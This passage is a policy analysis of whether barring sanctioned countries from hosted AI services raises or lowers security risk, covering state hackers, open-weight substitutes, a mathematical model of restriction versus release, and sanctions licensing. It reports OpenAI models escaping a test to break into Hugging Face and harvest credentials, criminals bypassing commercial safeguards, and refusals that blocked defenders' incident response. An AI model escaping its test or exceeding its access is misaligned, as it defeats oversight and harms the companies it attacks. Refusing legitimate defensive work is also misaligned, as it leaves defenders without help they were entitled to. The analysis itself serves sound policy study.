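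The published cases probably overrepresent careless users. The Iranian propaganda staff told Claude who employed them. Google says it took broader action against state hackers because of failures in the hackers' own security. More disciplined groups may have used the same services without being identified, so the mostly modest misuse in these reports could be a poor guide to what the best hackers do.

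### Have state hackers run open-weight models?

Leeron Walter of Teramind, a data protection company, told Goldman in March 2026 that Iran would "lean into unmonitored, locally deployed open-weight models". The reasoning is sound, but this was a forecast, and Walter described no actual case. Teramind also sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about such threats.

The one well-documented case of state hackers using an open-weight model is Russian. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported malware that got instructions from a version of Alibaba's Qwen while it ran. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. The malware used Qwen as a hosted service through Hugging Face, so an American company could in principle have seen and blocked the requests. The case shows that state hackers find open-weight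 models useful, but not that they run them on their own computers.

The clearest example of a private model in a state security operation comes from Mali, which Anthropic excludes but OpenAI and Google do not. A consultant there used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the national intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks, and a language model running on local machines writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledged that this had no effect on the finished platform. It found the local model only because the consultant had used Claude to design the system around it. The platform is used for domestic surveillance, not hacking, but a hacking group could also build a system with a hosted model and run it with a local one.

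Other evidence of AI use doesn't show which model was involved. Recorded Future cites several security firms that found signs of AI in Iranian malware during 2026. In one case, the sign was emojis in parts of the code where programmers rarely put them. Either Gemini or a copy of Qwen running on a laptop in Tehran could have written that code. The security firm Group-IB connected the code to earlier reports that the same hackers had experimented with Gemini, which makes Gemini a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

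Google had a similar problem with a criminal group's attack on a previously unknown flaw. Its Threat Intelligence Group was highly confident that the attackers had used AI and did not believe the model was Gemini, but did not say which model it was.

The published record is therefore biased toward hosted models. If Iranian hackers carried out 50 operations with hosted models and 50 with private ones, and providers detected half of the hosted operations and none of the private ones, the reports would describe 25 hosted cases and no private ones. The reports would be the same if there had been 500 private operations, or none, so counting published cases cannot show which kind is more common.

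The reports show that Iranian groups were still using ChatGPT and Claude in 2026 despite the risk of exposure. This disproves the strongest version of the prediction, that excluded hackers will abandon monitored services. The groups had good reason to stay, since hosted models are generally more capable and need no smuggled chips, and a lost account is easy to replace.

Hackers may also use both hosted and downloaded models. A careful group could ask Gemini to translate a profile or explain an error message, and use a downloaded model on its own machine for stolen files and its most incriminating requests. Google would then see mainly research, translation and routine coding, which is much of what it reports. But it would also report the same activity if these groups had no private models, so its reports can't show whether they divide their work this way.

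Claims from the criminal market are not much help either. The Google Threat Intelligence Group examined Xanthorox, a service for criminals that its sellers advertised as an independent model, and found that it relied on commercial hosted models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. Some of the "private" models that hackers are said to use may also rely on commercial hosted models.

Better evidence would probably have to come from outside the AI companies, from seized computers, leaked documents or a defector. Investigators might also find a local model packaged inside malware. Download records would help less, because they can show that someone downloaded Qwen, possibly from a disguised address, but not what that person did with it.

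### Iran's national AI platform

Iran has openly planned for AI that does not depend on foreign services. On 15 March 2025, officials unveiled a prototype national platform developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) reports that nearly 100 researchers and experts worked on it. Officials planned to test it during 2025, open it to selected companies and then the public, and release the final version in March 2026. Developers could build their own products on it, which would make it something like a domestic cloud.

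The government's description leaves the origin of its language models unclear. CISTC's *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements*, from an Iranian state science body, says that the developers used entirely indigenous technology, but also that they relied on local tools and open-source software. In CISTC's *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway*, Vice-President Hossein Afshin says that the platform uses domestic algorithms and does not rely on foreign APIs. Avoiding foreign APIs rules out sending questions to OpenAI or DeepSeek, but not running a downloaded copy of Qwen.

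Building on published weights would make sense for Iran, as it did for T-Bank in Russia, because a team of 100 with limited access to chips would struggle to train a strong model from scratch. One of the project's leaders admitted that the country lagged behind its neighbours in AI. If the developers did start from Chinese weights, the platform's safeguards could have untested changes like those in the Russian derivatives. Neither official account mentions safety tests.

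Unlike most other excluded countries, Iran has internet shutdowns as a reason to want local models. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads one of the institutes behind the platform, said it would keep working if the internet were cut off because it runs on the country's domestic network, according to Iran International's report on the unveiling. An 88-day internet blackout followed, beginning on 8 January 2026, according to Recorded Future. People cut off from the outside world would have been unable to use DeepSeek's website or reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, but they could still have used a model running on the domestic network or a laptop.

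The blackout probably affected the state's own operators less. A network of fake accounts that Recorded Future links to Iran switched to wartime propaganda within a day of the first strikes. Anthropic also found an official of one propaganda institution using Claude for a campaign about the war. Such users either kept their foreign connections or worked from abroad. Shutdowns may therefore push Iranian students and businesses towards local models more than they push state hackers.

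The war also exposed a weakness of a centralised platform. Early on 6 April 2026, a strike hit Sharif University, which The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) compares to Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Iranian authorities blamed the United States and Israel, and Iranians across the political spectrum condemned the attack. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that, according to state media, the strike damaged the university's data centre, and adds that the centre supports the national AI platform. This suggests some version of the platform was running by then, but doesn't show whether the final release planned for March had gone ahead.

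Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure at Iranian universities. Sharif was already under European, British and Japanese sanctions for its part in military and missile projects, and it has close ties to the Revolutionary Guards. If state hackers used the platform, its operators could see their requests but, because of those ties, would have little reason to block them.

The government plans to rebuild Sharif, three other major universities and the Pasteur Institute, a medical research centre. Iran Daily's *War-damaged universities, Pasteur Institute to be rebuilt via tax credits, official says* reports that tax credits will pay for the work, with help from the banks, because the state budget is tight. The data centre's models will have survived if anyone kept a copy on another machine, but even with funding, Iran would again have to get chips through the embargo to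 replace any that were destroyed.

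## Whether exclusion raises or lowers total risk

Iran's propaganda staff got useful work out of Claude, and in the process they told Anthropic who they were. A perfect block would have prevented both. The dispute over exclusion is partly about whether denying such users help matters more than losing information about them. It is also about the effect on the far larger number of people in the same countries who only want to do things like translate a letter or protect a hospital's network.

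### The argument for containment

Exclusion can reduce misuse even if some people get around it. A hacker in Tehran who wants to use Claude has to buy foreign phone numbers, replace banned accounts and trust resellers who may be thieves, none of which a hacker in Paris has to do. People who can't do this go without the most capable models, and those who can still use them on servers that the provider monitors. Defenders elsewhere can use the same models to fix security flaws before attackers have equally capable ones.

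The most valuable effect of exclusion may be the extra time it provides. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner calls the period between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to almost everyone an "adaptation buffer". Toner considers it hopeless to permanently stop a given level of ability from spreading, because the cost of reproducing it falls so fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. But Toner supports limited delays if governments use them, for instance to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. AISI similarly treats the four to seven months by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking as time for defenders to prepare.

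Another argument, mainly about China, is that exclusion makes it harder to train a rival model by distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House later said that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from an Anthropic model, though CyberScoop noted that it gave no details of how it knew. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. If Anthropic's figures are right, they show why a company might want to exclude Chinese laboratories, but also that the exclusion worked badly. Without it, the laboratories might have taken more, and more cheaply.

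To show that containment works, researchers would need evidence that attackers in excluded countries achieve less, or achieve it later, than similar attackers with official access, and that defenders use the time they gain. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups of attackers, and the evidence on defenders is mixed. Aspen Digital, a technology policy group, finds that Mythos and other new models sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, says defenders fixed the flaws these models found far faster than attackers exploited new ones. They could both be right, since Aspen Digital compares repairs with discoveries and Saxe compares them with attacks.

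### The argument for displacement

In April 2026 Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, made the opposing argument, that restricting access "without governed alternatives" does not remove the demand for AI. People instead turn to informal channels, become more dependent on foreign clouds or move to providers outside Western rules. Activity that could have been audited then continues with very little oversight. Gomes was writing mainly about proposals to restrict open-weight models and their effect on poorer countries, but the reasoning applies at least as well to blocks on hosted services, since a blocked user can download another model.

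Saxe says the move could matter for security because hosted providers keep logs, which could expose an attacker's techniques, goals and targets if the provider later discovered the activity. Saxe thinks this risk held many attackers back until June 2026, when GLM-5.2 removed it by offering comparable ability on eight privately run Nvidia H200 chips. On this view, a block that pushes a hacker from Claude to a private copy of GLM-5.2 helps the hacker avoid detection.

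Even a company that publishes weights accepts much of this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM. The paper concedes that developers of open-weight models cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. It adds that a hosted provider can attach a hidden label to the text and images its model produces, but the owner of a private copy can remove the label. Z.ai has a commercial interest in playing these problems down, which makes the concession more credible.

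The evidence that blocks cause this kind of movement is much weaker. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade chip controls but not that anyone changed models. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees were presumably still using services such as ChatGPT, where the provider can monitor what they do.

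Better evidence would show that people moved because of a block, that they would otherwise have stayed on a monitored service, and that more harm followed. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to trace how open-weight models spread and what people do with them, because use is decentralised. If displacement is happening on a large scale, most of the evidence for it is therefore hidden. This makes the argument hard to confirm, but the missing evidence doesn't count in its favour.

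### Commey's model: who is delayed longer?

A restriction that delays attackers can still be a bad idea if it delays defenders more. Commey modeled this mathematically, with a laboratory that must decide whether to release a powerful AI model. If it restricts access, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders both look for an adequate substitute by any route they can find.

Each group finds one after a random time. Commey assumes that the chance of success in the next month stays the same however long the search has already lasted. A single yearly rate, λ (lambda), then describes each group's search, which takes 1/λ years on average. The rate is λ_S for adversaries and λ_D for defenders.

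Early access is worth more than late access, so the model also needs a discount rate, ρ (rho). At Commey's value of 0.35, access at a moment one year from now counts about 30 percent less than access today. If a group finds a substitute at time T, its access from then on is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all possible values of T gives the group's discounted access:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A rises whenever λ rises. Under restriction, adversaries therefore get more discounted access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. These are Commey's baseline numbers, with some simple results worked out from them:

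| | Adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute, per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average search | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Discounted access under restriction | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Discounted access with immediate release | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Loss caused by restriction | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Chance of still having no substitute after one year | 39% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the model to the group | 1.10 | 0.95 |
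| Capability that release would add, one year on | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Adversaries get 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) = 2.09 and defenders get 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05) = 1.90. Immediate release would give each group 2.86, so restriction hurts both, but it hurts defenders more.

The last row of the table shows the effect of release after one year, when it makes a difference only to those who would otherwise still have no substitute. Release therefore adds 1.10 × e^(−0.95) = 0.43 to the adversaries' expected capability and 0.95 × e^(−0.70) = 0.47 to the defenders'. The defenders gain slightly more, even though the model is less useful to them, because more of them would still be searching for a substitute.

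Release can be unsafe even when adversaries search faster than defenders, because it can still help the adversaries more. Commey gives an example in which adversaries need six months on average and defenders two years, but the model is five times as useful to an adversary as to a defender. After one year, release adds 5 × e^(−2) = 0.68 to the adversaries and e^(−0.5) = 0.61 to the defenders.

Restriction still prevents less harm when adversaries can find a substitute quickly. In a simplified version of the model, Commey proves that there is at most one search rate, λ_S, at which the better policy changes from restriction to release. Suppose that adversaries would do 10 units of harm if they had the model from the start, and that release would bring everyone else a net benefit of 4 units. Under restriction, adversaries eventually find a substitute and do 10 × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) units of harm. Restriction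 is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 4 units, so this harm must stay below 6. With ρ at 0.35, it reaches 6 when λ_S is 0.525, so release is better if adversaries take less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute.

Some situations have no such threshold. If release would enable enough crime by casual attackers, who cannot realistically find a substitute themselves, restriction is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find one. If the benefits of release are large enough, release is better regardless of that speed.

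Commey also built a fuller version that compares four policies:

- controlled access through a hosted service or a similar gate;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release;
- immediate release of weights with safety training;
- immediate release with minimal restrictions.

At the baseline values, early access for defenders ranks narrowly ahead of immediate release with safety training, and controlled access comes third. Nobody has measured these values, which Commey chose to illustrate the mechanism, and changing them readily changes the ranking. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs at each of three range widths. Controlled access was the best policy in 7.7 percent of the combinations with narrow ranges, 18.3 percent with medium ranges and 32.3 percent with wide ones. Because the ranges are assumed, these percentages are not the probability that controlled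 access is right.

In Commey's calculations, the best choice depends more on how much damage unskilled people would do with a model than on how quickly adversaries could find a substitute. With medium ranges, controlled access was best in 25.3 percent of cases when adversaries found substitutes slowly and 12.9 percent when they found them fast. It was best in 2.5 percent of cases when misuse by casual attackers was low and 38.2 percent when that misuse was high. Much of the public argument, however, concerns whether China or Iran could get a similar model anyway.

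The model can also be used to test the claim that delay gives defenders time to prepare. A head start helps only if defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. If deployment takes two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year head start works only 11 percent of the time, and making it unlimited would barely improve those odds.

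### Where the model fits sanctions badly

Commey compares a laboratory's choices about a model that it alone controls. American officials, by contrast, must decide whether Cubans should have a hosted American service when Qwen, GLM and Kimi are already public. Commey's scheme treats a hosted service as the controlled option, so the case for or against releasing a model is not the same as the case for or against letting Cubans use ChatGPT.

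Adding a hosted service is also less risky than releasing weights. Commey counts a one-time penalty against every open release because nobody can recall the copies, whereas a provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours. Commey also assumes that casual misuse under controlled access is 4 percent of the level with minimally restricted weights. That figure is as illustrative as the others, but controlled access surely does reduce casual misuse.

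One of Commey's special cases is closer to the situation under sanctions. If a state adversary already has an adequate substitute, restricting another model does not weaken it. Release is then worthwhile if the benefits to ordinary users, plus the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, outweigh the extra casual misuse and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights. For a hosted service, that disadvantage nearly disappears. The formula also omits what a provider learns when attackers use its service, which matters a great deal here and would strengthen the case for access.

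Commey gives attackers and defenders separate rates for finding substitutes. A country block applies to everyone with a Belarusian or Iranian address, but attackers and defenders don't have the same ways round it. An intelligence agency can set up companies abroad, buy stolen accounts and smuggle chips. A hospital's small IT team is unlikely to break the law to use a better chatbot. Attackers in excluded countries therefore probably find substitutes faster than defenders do, and restriction favours attackers when that is the case.

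However, Commey assumes that the two groups' searches are independent. In excluded countries, the main substitutes are public releases, which reach everyone on the same day. When Z.ai publishes a new GLM, a hacking group and a bank can both download it immediately. The gap between them then depends on who has the chips and staff to use the model, so the gap may be large for the biggest models and small for one that runs on an ordinary server.

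The people who benefit from access to a model and the people harmed by its misuse are often in different countries. A security team in Minsk protects local systems, while a hacking group in the same city may attack systems in Warsaw. An estimate of worldwide risk has to count both effects. Officials in Washington may give little weight to the safety of a Belarusian hospital, and they may see a better-defended Russian ministry as a loss. Some of the disagreement about exclusion is about whose safety counts, which better measurements would not settle.

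### State hackers

The same open model can be adequate for one job and useless for another, so judging substitutes job by job is more informative than classing them as simply adequate or inadequate, as Commey does. Where an open model is good enough, excluding people from hosted models takes little ability away from anyone who can run or rent the open one. The main losses are the provider's monitoring and any extra help defenders would have got. Where the open model falls short, exclusion can still delay an attacker.

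Open models are already good enough for translation, research on targets and routine malware, the tasks for which Iranian and North Korean groups most often used Gemini and ChatGPT. A perfect block would therefore leave these groups about as capable as before and considerably harder to monitor. Google and Anthropic have been able to report on them only because the groups can get around the existing block.

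Exclusion can still withhold the most advanced capabilities. In December 2026, OpenAI's best models could finish the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro could not. But a state group doesn't have to wait for the next open model. Commey combines several routes to a substitute by adding their rates, since the group needs only the first one to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a group takes three months on average to arrange disguised access to a new American model, and that an equally good open model arrives after six months on average. The rates are 4 and 2 per year, which add to 6, so the average delay is two months.

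Much of the protection at this level comes from vetting customers, which a company can do in any country. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected institutions, so criminals had no right to it, whatever their nationality. Vetting can fail too. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Still, excluding whole countries adds fairly little protection against a state agency that would fail the vetting anyway.

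Opening ordinary services to everyone in Iran could restore some oversight of its state hackers, but it would also make them harder to pick out among millions of teachers and shopkeepers. A provider can now close an account just for being Iranian. Under open access, it would have to find evidence of misuse first. Supporters of the displacement argument tend to leave this out. It weakens the case for access, though probably not by much, since hackers who hide their location already blend in with customers elsewhere.

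### Ordinary criminals

Ordinary criminals may gain more from AI than state hackers because they start with less skill. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that fairly unsophisticated people can now rent a capable model to do continuously what once took a team of experienced hackers. In Commey's model, too, a casual attacker has almost no chance of finding a substitute for a restricted AI system, so releasing the system gives that attacker nearly the full benefit.

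A scammer in Russia can already get persuasive messages from a Chinese chatbot or a small downloaded model, so exclusion from ChatGPT prevents little fraud. Saxe expects criminals to use modified open models to run long scams in convincing everyday language, with little human supervision. Exclusion may even make matters slightly worse if the scammer moves to a service that refuses fewer requests, as DeepSeek's models did in the American tests of 2025.

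Serious hacking is different because the best open models need expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk from the largest open-weight models among well-resourced attackers. A small-time criminal in Minsk can neither run Kimi K3 at home nor pass vetting for restricted American models. Exclusion probably delays such a criminal more than it delays a state agency. However, a hosted provider's refusals and account bans would stop much of the same activity even if Belarus were a supported country, so exclusion partly duplicates existing protection.

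The delay could also be short. Saxe predicts a black market in which criminals pay for access to open models on someone else's computers, as they already buy malware and stolen passwords. This market would remove the hardware barrier without creating an American record of what customers did. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in July 2026. Criminals are evidently ready for such tools, but the report does not name the model behind the attack, so we can't tell from it whether the market Saxe predicts has begun.

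### Defenders and the Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence about defenders comes from Hugging Face, which is not in an excluded country. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test and broke into Hugging Face, which did not know at the time who was attacking it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's computers. Over a weekend, AI agents collected credentials and moved into several groups of machines. They took so many thousands of small steps that the security team needed AI to work out what had happened.

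The team first sent the attack records to leading models through commercial APIs. The records were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company. They used the model to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

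David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". The case shows that a model's refusals can obstruct defenders when they most need help, and that an open model can do the work instead.

The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence about exclusion. Hugging Face was a supported customer, and the obstacle was a safeguard that applies in every country. If OpenAI had served Iran, a bank in Tehran in the same position would presumably have met the same refusals. The bank could also have downloaded GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face did, if it had suitable hardware. Exclusion would therefore have put the bank at little disadvantage on this task. The incident supports keeping open models available at least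 as much as it supports lifting blocks.

Other details limit what the case can show. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and nobody ran a matched comparison of how often they would refuse similar work or how much GLM-5.2 added. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue has an interest in this interpretation. The company said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The break-in also came from an OpenAI test, not from a criminal or a foreign state. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had run the test without the filters normally applied to customers' requests.

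After the break-in, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security teams, which gave Hugging Face a way to avoid similar refusals in future. A hospital in Havana or a bank in Tehran doesn't have that option because it can't become an OpenAI customer. Exclusion harms defenders most when a task is beyond the ability of open models and the hosted models are available only to vetted teams.

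How often that happens is uncertain. Much security work does not need the best model. The security company Aisle combines proprietary models with open ones that it has trained on its own expertise, and its founder says this finds flaws in well-protected software at a fraction of the cost of relying on the largest models, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Aisle sells this approach, so its cost claim needs some caution. Woodward and Rogoyski also find that AI-run attacks so far have mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A Cuban hospital can fix all of those without a frontier model, though it may lack the staff.

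Exclusion probably does the most harm to the security of local software. Large companies with early access to Mythos can repair browsers and operating systems, which helps users in excluded countries if they can get the updates. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* points out that models do less well on unfamiliar programs, such as industrial control systems and the software inside medical devices. Nobody in California is going to check the program that runs a Belarusian water company's pumps, and exclusion shuts out the Belarusian engineers who could. A foreign attacker with the best model could still use it to look for flaws in that program.

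### Civilian users and accidents

Most people in excluded countries are neither attackers nor security staff, and the main risk for them is accidents, which neither the argument for containment nor Commey's model covers. An accountant in Damascus who would have used ChatGPT may instead use DeepSeek's website, a small downloaded model or a local product that its maker never tested. The difference hardly matters for writing a letter, but it matters more when an organisation connects a model to patient records or payments.

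Exclusion can also make accidents more likely to happen together. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie many products, a flaw in one model can cause similar failures in every product built on it at once. If a country's banks, clinics and ministries all use products based on Qwen, they may share a weakness without knowing it. If they could also use American services, some would probably choose a model with different flaws.

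Exclusion also has one clear effect in the other direction. Low usage figures for Belarus and Cuba suggest that it keeps many people from using AI at all, and people who don't use AI can't have accidents with it. This would lower the count of AI accidents without necessarily making anyone safer. A clinic that goes without a model still makes mistakes, including some that a good model would have caught. Whether the clinic is better off depends on the quality of the model it would have used, and no study compares the two outcomes in an excluded country.

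The balance probably differs by country. The case for exclusion is strongest in North Korea, where the state runs large hacking and fraud operations and very few civilians can reach the internet, so the block harms almost nobody else. The case is weak in Cuba, where published reports of AI misuse show little sign of comparable hackers and the people affected are mostly students, small businesses and hospitals. For Iran and Russia, the answer depends on how much one values a short delay in access to the newest models. Both have capable state hackers who can get around the block, and tens of millions of ordinary users and defenders, most of whom have fewer ways to do so. Exclusion most likely raises total risk slightly in these two countries for work that open models already do well. It may still lower the risk from abilities that only the newest closed models have, for a few months at a time,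 if defenders use those months.

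## Measures that would change the effect of exclusion

Governments have options between keeping the present blocks and lifting them all. They could let civilians back onto monitored services, make new open models harder to get, help people test the models they already have, or build checks into chips.

### Licensed access for civilians

The United States already permits some internet services for Iran under a general licence, which lets anyone who meets its terms do something sanctions would otherwise prohibit, without applying first. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issued General License D-2 in September 2022 to give Iranians better access to the internet. It replaced a licence that had not been updated for more than eight years, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2022). In May 2024 OFAC moved the terms into its permanent Iran regulations as section 560.540, though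 many people still call them D-2.

The rule covers services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet". OFAC's examples include chat, email, e-learning platforms and automated translation, but not AI chatbots. Guidance from OFAC (2024) gives some idea of how the rule might apply to chatbots. A cloud service also qualifies if it supports something else that sanctions law allows, such as publishing or the sale of medicine. Office software qualifies, but payroll and other business management software generally doesn't.

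A chatbot can translate a letter, which the rule allows, and then calculate a payroll, which the rule probably does not. When a company sells several programs as a package, OFAC requires each to qualify separately, and a cautious lawyer could apply the same logic to a chatbot. A Persian translation and tutoring app built on an American model would have a much stronger claim to qualify than an agent that runs a firm's accounts. The rule also excludes the Iranian government, with a narrow exception, so state hospitals and public universities may not qualify.

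Even where the law allows a service, companies often refuse to provide it. In *The Right to Science Under Siege*, Jafarbeklou (2026), a legal researcher in Iran, describes trying to reach various services from Tehran in December 2025. Gemini displayed a message that the country was not supported, and OpenAI's site loaded but did not accept Iranian phone numbers for registration. Jafarbeklou argues that checking whether a user is a student or a sanctioned organisation costs a company far more than it could earn in Iran, so a blanket ban is the cheapest choice. Companies were reluctant even before chatbots. In *U.S. Treasury's New General License D2 Advances Internet Freedom in Iran*, the Center for Human Rights in Iran complained that they had refused to offer products that were clearly legal even under the previous licence. Syria is still missing from the companies' lists of supported countries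 after sanctions relief, which also suggests that permission alone is not enough.

Jafarbeklou proposes that OFAC promise large technology companies, in comfort letters, that it will not penalise them for giving Iranians free scientific and development tools. Free tools would also avoid the payment problem, since American banks may not debit or credit Iranian accounts.

A letter from the Treasury would not bind the Commerce Department, however. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that the reasoning behind the June order to Anthropic could extend to other developers and to remote access in general. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the order in court, arguing that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers. If the department's view prevails, a company might need permission from both departments to serve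 a student in Iran.

American policy moved further from this proposal in the second half of 2026. On 24 August, the Treasury announced Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to press Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and make peace. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) lists five licences that OFAC suspended that day, and Section 560.540 is not among them. But Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026) notes that the Treasury also exposed foreign firms to possible sanctions for dealing with Iran's technology sector. *September 10, 2026* (2026), a post on the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions, reports that OFAC adopted a presumption of denial for individual Iran licences on that date, with exceptions where the law requires approval or in cases such as danger to life. A chatbot company that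 is unsure whether the general licence covers it would now face that presumption if it applied for an individual licence.

If officials reconsidered the exclusion, a sensible pilot might offer Iranians a free hosted chatbot with the usual refusals and monitoring, but without the strongest hacking abilities. It would mainly reduce accidents, by giving people an alternative to untested local models, and might also reduce some petty crime. OFAC, the company and perhaps the Commerce Department would have to agree, and the Iranian government could still block the service.

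Allowing customers in Iran could help the Iranian state, because its security units would be harder to pick out among legitimate customers. But the licence does not cover the Iranian government, so the company could still close those units' accounts once it identified them, without needing evidence of misuse.

Monitoring could endanger users too. If an activist has to register with an Iranian phone number, the security services may be able to intercept the code the company sends. Letting people register without a phone would protect activists but make it easier for banned users to return. A pilot would carry one of these risks, and easier registration seems the better choice for a chatbot with limited abilities.

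### Controls on the distribution of open weights

Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. After a model is published, a government can't recall downloaded copies, but it can put pressure on the developer of the next version, the websites that distribute the model, the cloud companies that run it and the suppliers of chips.

American officials considered several such measures during the summer of 2026. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the Trump administration would almost certainly put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Listing Moonshot could make its next model harder to train, but it would not stop anyone in Minsk from downloading the current one, because the list restricts only what a company receives.

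Making American firms liable for hosting Chinese models would affect distribution more directly, but the files would remain on Alibaba's ModelScope, and Yandex and MTS could still sell Qwen. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Many of them profit from open models, but they are right that such restrictions would mostly hurt American users, who include security teams and independent testers.

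Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes a proposal to declare a national emergency and restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models. The emergency powers law exempts informational materials, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Whether model weights qualify is an open legal question, so a ban under this law would probably end up in court.

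*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Lawmakers would first have to decide which act to prohibit. A ban on publishing would leave existing copies alone, while a ban on possession would require the police to search private computers for files that look like any others. The law would also need to define when a derivative counts as the same model. If changing a few weights were enough to escape the ban, evading it would be trivial, but a ban on every descendant of Qwen would make more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face illegal.

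Washington also lacks authority over most of the publishers, so it could not make Alibaba obey stricter export rules. Cheung and Wang slightly overstate the problem when they say that Beijing's support for open weights exploits the absence of American legal tools for regulating published weights. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that withdrawing the Biden administration's rule left the underlying export control law intact, so the Commerce Department could narrow the exemption for published material.

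An effective ban would therefore need China's cooperation. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) calls open-weight governance an unusually promising subject for the US and Chinese governments, if both act in good faith. American media had reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was on the agenda for a summit. Both governments have reason to fear criminals and terrorists with powerful models, and China's draft export controls would give it a licensing system. A joint rule on releasing the strongest new models could delay when hackers in Russia, Iran and North Korea can download them. It would do less to stop China from privately giving a model to Russia.

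Some options fall between open release and a ban. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but argues that open models should meet the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also reject the choice between fully open and fully closed. One compromise is to let only approved researchers download models above some level of risk. Meta tried something similar with its first Llama model in February 2023, but someone posted the weights online within about a week. An approval scheme would also probably exclude honest researchers in Havana, since they would be hard to vet and sanctions might forbid dealing with them.

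Critics of all these controls argue that the controls burden honest users more than dangerous ones. According to another article in Just Security, export controls on open models would require developers to check their customers' identities, which would destroy open access without doing much about foreign risks. The Atlantic Council prefers to "regulate conduct, not code". That works for a fraudster in the United States, whom the police can arrest, but American law has little power over a North Korean state hacker. Limits before publication are the only controls on the model itself that could have much effect on such users. This is a reason to save those limits for models clearly more dangerous than anything already available.

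### Sharing tests, tools and warnings

Safety researchers could help people in excluded countries without giving them a more capable model. They could start by publishing a set of harmful requests in Russian and Persian, with similar harmless requests to catch models that refuse everything. Companies such as T-Bank could then compare a derivative model with its original without writing their own test. A second set could test whether an agent asks before acting on ambiguous office tasks, such as merging duplicate patient records.

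Published filters that screen requests and answers would help operators restore some protection to a model that has lost its built-in safeguards. Incident warnings could name the affected versions, the fault and a way to limit the damage, as software makers' security notices do. Contractors would have to tell customers which model they started from, which a buyer can require by contract even in a country with no AI safety law.

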